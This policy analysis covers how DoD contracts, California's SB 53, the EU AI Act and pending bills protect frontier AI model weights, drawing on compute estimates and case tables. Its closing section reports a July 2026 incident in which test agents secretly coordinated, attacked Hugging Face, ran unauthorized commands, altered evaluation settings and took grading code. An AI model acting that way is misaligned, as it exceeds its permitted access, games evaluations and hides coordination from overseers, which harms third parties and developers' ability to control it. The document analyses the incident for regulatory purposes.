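Some records of the 2025 awards are now public because The Intercept, a news site, sued for them. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the site obtained more than 400 pages. They cover all four companies and include one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks. In September the site was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents. Many of the pages are heavily redacted, so failing to find a clause on model weights would not prove that none exists.

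The $100 million column has so many unknowns because the May 2026 agreements came without prices. The test adds up all of a company's AI contracts with DoD, including small ones that attract little notice. Poulson, for example, reports a separate $3.5 million contract between OpenAI and US Cyber Command. Microsoft and Amazon also sell DoD a great deal of ordinary cloud computing, and it is unclear how much of that would count as AI.

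*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Under Secretary Emil Michael's estimate that about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers by September 10. As DoD removes the copies of Claude used for that work, the government's strictest security rules apply to less of what Anthropic makes.

But the procurement route may still partly reach Anthropic. Section 1513 covers AI that DoD "or an element of the Department" acquires. The National Security Agency is part of DoD and was using Anthropic's Mythos model, according to news reports in April. If the agency still has an agreement for Mythos, Section 1513 could apply to that model's weights while the rest of the department treats Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

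### How sure are the compute figures?

Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so the table relies on outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, listed 33 models in mid-2025 that it believed had used at least 10^25 operations. Only two of its numerical estimates exceeded 10^26: 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 and 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Epoch rated the first estimate high-precision and called the second speculative. In October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that analysts also put recent OpenAI models above 10^26 and that other major labs would probably cross that threshold soon.

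They almost certainly have. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest current models at about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, and names Mythos 5 as the probable example and GPT-5.5 as a possible one. No company has confirmed that figure, but the labs' hardware points the same way. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates computing capacity at the end of 2025 in units of one Nvidia H100 chip:

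- OpenAI had about 1.7 million.
- Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million.
- Anthropic had about 1.2 million.
- Meta's superintelligence lab had about 1 million.
- SpaceX's AI unit had about 615,000.

An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Running at a third of that speed, the smallest of these fleets would pass 10^26 operations in about six days. The labs also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments, but a tenth of the SpaceX fleet would reach 10^26 in two months. All five companies have very likely crossed that threshold by now, including Meta, although the largest Meta model on Epoch's 2025 list was at only 5.2 × 10^25.

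There is much less evidence for the other companies. Epoch reviewed Microsoft's releases in 2025 and listed none of them, nor did it list any Amazon, DeepSeek or Moonshot model. But it named 22 models it could not rule out, and the list is about 18 months old. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 was on the list at 1.8 × 10^25. Mistral's two entries, at 1.1 and 2.1 × 10^25, are rough estimates close enough to the EU's threshold that at least one could fall below it.

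When a developer discloses too little, Epoch often estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. In tests on models whose compute it knew, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 4.6 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V2, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. If a state attorney general suspected that a company had crossed the threshold without admitting it, such an estimate would not be enough to prove it, and the attorney general would have to demand the company's records.

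Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. This fits the table, where five are near certain to be covered and Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA are possible. The same article claims that no current model meets the threshold, but Grok-3 had already met it in February 2025. That claim is also hard to reconcile with the estimate, because SB 53 covers only companies that have at least started training such a model.

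Revenue is less in doubt. OpenAI and Anthropic each take in tens of billions of dollars a year. Revenue from SpaceX's rocket and satellite business counts toward xAI's total because the state laws include affiliates.

OpenAI would also fall in the top tier of the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. That tier covers developers that spend at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. About half of the 2025 compute went to research and training, so OpenAI probably spent more than $10 billion on development within two years.

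### The systems

The second table covers a large lab that sells to both DoD and the public and trains models with more than 10^26 operations. Its state-law column describes California's duty to have and follow a plan for securing model weights. New York's duty begins in January 2027 and Illinois's a year later.

| System | Clause 7012 | Section 1513, once DoD writes its rules | State laws | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (July text, not law) |
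|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government enclave | Yes, if it holds controlled unclassified data; other rules cover classified work | Yes, if DoD acquired the model | Yes, unless a federal contract conflicts (California only) | Not for a version used only for defense | Yes |
| Commercial service | Only if controlled data enters | Arguably, if DoD acquired the same model | Yes, on the better reading | Yes | Yes |
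| Unreleased internal model | No | No | Yes | Unclear if the lab never sells it | Yes |
| Training cluster | No | Only material that also went into an acquired model | The weights, once training passes 10^26 | Yes, including the building, for models sold in Europe | The weights, once training passes 10^26 |
| Research code and methods | Only if the lab developed them for DoD or DoD controls them | Yes, if they went into an acquired model | No | Possibly | No |
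| Cloud host | If it holds controlled data | If it has its own DoD agreement | No duty of its own | No duty of its own | No routine duty of its own |
| Outside contractor or tester | If its work involves controlled data | If it has its own DoD agreement | No duty of its own | Background checks under the voluntary code, if it can reach the weights | No duty of its own |

Contracts could protect research code more than the statutes do. Section 1513 lists source code, methods and algorithms, while the three state laws mention only weights. The preamble to the EU act includes algorithms among the things a developer might secure, but the binding text does not. A better training method can be worth more to a rival lab than a finished model, because it improves every later model. But DoD has not yet published any requirements under Section 1513, so for now only a lab's own precautions and ordinary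 trade secret law protect its code.

The cloud host matters more than its place in the table suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. Most copies of their weights are therefore in buildings run by other companies. SpaceX, one of DoD's AI suppliers, has also begun renting capacity to Google and to Anthropic, which DoD has excluded.

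The state laws place no duties on cloud companies that host AI models. Section 1513 could fill part of that gap because it covers companies that store or host AI for DoD. If Microsoft hosts an OpenAI model for the military, DoD could require the company to protect that model's weights, arguably including commercial copies in its other data centers.

CoreWeave is not among the eight companies that signed in May. Unless it has another agreement to host AI for DoD, a requirement under Section 1513 would not bind it, even if it held a copy of the same weights. SpaceX's agreement would not protect Anthropic's weights on SpaceX machines unless DoD had acquired the model.

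The state laws and the EU code also leave gaps around outside testers. A lab may hire a firm to attack its newest model weeks before release, when few of its own employees have used it. The state laws require a plan against theft of the weights, not against unauthorized use like the April breach at Anthropic. The EU code's background checks apply to people who could access the weights, so they don't cover a tester who only sends the model questions.

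### A supplier covered only in its enclave

OpenAI, Google and SpaceX are in this position. DoD's rules can set strict requirements for the servers on which the military runs their models without covering the servers on which the companies train them.

DoD's buying strategy will create more such enclaves. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake and that the department's main aim was now to have several. OpenAI's and xAI's models recently joined GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. Each new supplier adds another guarded military copy of a model, while the original weights stay on commercial servers under the developer's own rules. But having several suppliers does let DoD refuse a lab with poor security without losing access to AI altogether.

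The state laws require these three companies to have a plan for protecting the rest of their weights. Reflection, a start-up backed by NVIDIA, may not face even that requirement. Warren cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that it plans to spend billions of dollars on a data center in Korea, so it may soon train models above the American compute threshold. California would then count it as a frontier developer, but it would need a security plan only if its revenue, combined with that of any company that controls it, exceeded $500 million. Otherwise, DoD would be running its model on secret networks while no public law required Reflection to protect the original weights.

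### A developer outside both routes

A start-up that sells nothing could rent the computing power for 10^26 operations for roughly $250 million, assuming $3 an hour for each H100 and the same one-third efficiency as before. Investors have given AI start-ups without a product far more than that.

Once training began, the start-up would be a frontier developer under California law, but its main duty would be to report critical safety incidents, which rarely include thefts of weights. The EU's rules would not apply, because the start-up has put nothing on the European market. The FRONTIER Act would require it to report any theft of weights, but not to have a security plan, because it has no revenue.

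Existing federal powers would still apply. The Commerce Department could restrict the transfer of the start-up's weights to foreigners, or send it questions under the Defense Production Act. Both depend on officials knowing that the company has a model worth stealing. The state laws do little to inform them, since a developer with no revenue doesn't have to publish a plan that would reveal the model.

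A company that skipped products to work directly on superintelligence would stay below the $500 million revenue threshold for longest, and its unreleased model might be the most dangerous one in the country to lose. Other start-ups are less worrying. Most trail the leading labs, and any that want to earn back their investment must eventually sell something, at which point rapid growth would take them past the threshold.

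### Weights that are already public

Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of their main models for anyone to download, and NVIDIA, Mistral and Amazon have done so for some of theirs. Once weights are public, there is no reason to protect them from theft. The state laws protect only "unreleased" weights, the FRONTIER Act protects only "nonpublic" ones, and the EU code's security duties end on publication.

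In practice, neither route reaches Chinese developers. Congress has banned government purchases of DeepSeek's products, so DoD cannot write security terms into a contract with DeepSeek. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer has no exception for foreign companies, but California would struggle to investigate or fine a firm in Hangzhou. This gap matters less for models that developers give away, because Americans lose little if someone steals them.

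The quality of these free models affects how important it is to protect everyone else's weights. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. A thief who copies a leading public model therefore gains perhaps a four-month head start over someone who waits for a comparable free one.

That is a fair argument against very expensive protection for ordinary commercial models, but it is weaker for the strongest models. The comparison leaves out unreleased models, which a spy would most want. Four months is also a long time for a hostile state to have an attack tool that defenders cannot yet download. A spy inside the lab may also take its methods, which would shorten the wait for the next model.

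Security still matters before an open-weight model is released, because someone who corrupts its training data or alters its weights affects everyone who downloads it. The state laws cover tampering with unreleased weights, so a large developer's plan has to address this until release. No American law requires such a plan from a developer below the compute or revenue threshold. The state laws also don't forbid developers to publish dangerous weights, although a large developer has to assess the catastrophic risk first.

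### Capable models below the line

A compute threshold misses models that become highly capable with relatively little compute. Epoch AI estimated that training used 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4 (2023) and 3.4 × 10^25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). The estimates are imprecise, but the newer model was far more capable with less than twice the compute, and both are well below a threshold of 10^26.

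A model can also use more training compute without being markedly more capable. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, the largest training run it then knew of. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspected that Grok 4 lacked improvements in training methods that other labs had made.

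The laws can miss some models even at companies they cover. SB 53 requires a large developer to plan for the security of its frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the company uses a giant model to teach a small one, the small model's own training may take far fewer operations. The company could then leave the small model out of its plan, although a thief could run it on much cheaper hardware.

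The EU misses fewer models because its compute threshold is ten times lower and it can designate models below that threshold. American legislators could copy both features. Lowering the threshold alone would cover many weak models, because compute keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then the American threshold may cover many models that nobody would bother to steal and still miss some efficient ones that are worth stealing. The revenue test will keep the number of covered companies small either way.

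### OpenAI's July incident as a test

The attack that OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful check on both tables, because it began in a test, spread to research computers and involved no customer. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

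On July 19, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). The agents appear to have copied no model weights. If so, most of the instruments written to protect weights were irrelevant to this incident.

Clause 7012 would have applied only if the agents had reached a system holding DoD's controlled information, and the research computers presumably held none. If the agents had reached such a system, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report, because the clause's definition of a cyber incident does not require a human attacker. It is unknown whether OpenAI's agreements with DoD required it to report the incident.

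The agreements do show that DoD expected the labs to advise it on this kind of danger. According to contract language quoted in the AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, which carries part of Biddle's article, frontier AI companies can help DoD understand the risks of upcoming models and "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, questions whether companies whose models have broken into other firms' networks are fit to give that advice.

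California's SB 53 was in force, but OpenAI probably did not have to report the attack under it. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The closest reporting category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. A secret message board might count, and the exception for tests designed to elicit deception might not apply, since the test was about hacking. But the state would also have to show that the behavior demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

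SB 53 is deliberately narrow. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than one the governor had vetoed the year before. SB 53 still requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, which must address models that circumvent oversight during internal use.

Of the laws in force in July, the EU's were the most likely to apply. OpenAI has signed the EU code, which calls for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Running commands without permission on research computers is arguably such a breach. However, the rules may not have covered the model under test if OpenAI had not put it on the European market, and the Commission could not fine anyone until August.

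The laws and bills that are not yet working would have covered more:

- *Section 1513.* The law covers "software used for evaluating the trustworthiness" of an AI system that DoD acquires. OpenAI's grading code might qualify if DoD had acquired the model under test, though a hacking score is not obviously a measure of trustworthiness. DoD could then have required OpenAI to secure the code, but has not yet written any requirements.
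- *The Banks–Gillibrand bill.* OpenAI would have had to report a model that acted without authorization within seven days of finding the matter material, or within 72 hours if it posed an acute risk to national security. This assumes that the bill's word "contracts" includes other transaction agreements, the form of OpenAI's 2025 award.
- *S. 4656, Senator Gillibrand's bill on military AI.* This is the closest match. The U.S. Senate text lists the unauthorized alteration of "evaluation pipelines" as an incident, and also "unauthorized autonomous action" by a model. It covers any "other agreement" with DoD, so the form of the award would not matter. The defense secretary would first have to designate the model as significant for national security.
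- *The FRONTIER Act.* The July text counts "loss of control" as an incident. Several hundred agents attacking another company would seem to meet any sensible definition, but the bill does not give one.

Coverage would differ if another company had run the test. Meta has no announced agreement with DoD, so Section 1513 and the two Senate bills on defense suppliers would probably not have covered it, but the FRONTIER Act would have. A start-up with nothing on sale would have had to file a report under the FRONTIER Act, and also under SB 53 if the test involved deception, which is doubtful. It would not have needed a framework, so California would have had no promise to enforce about containing its agents.
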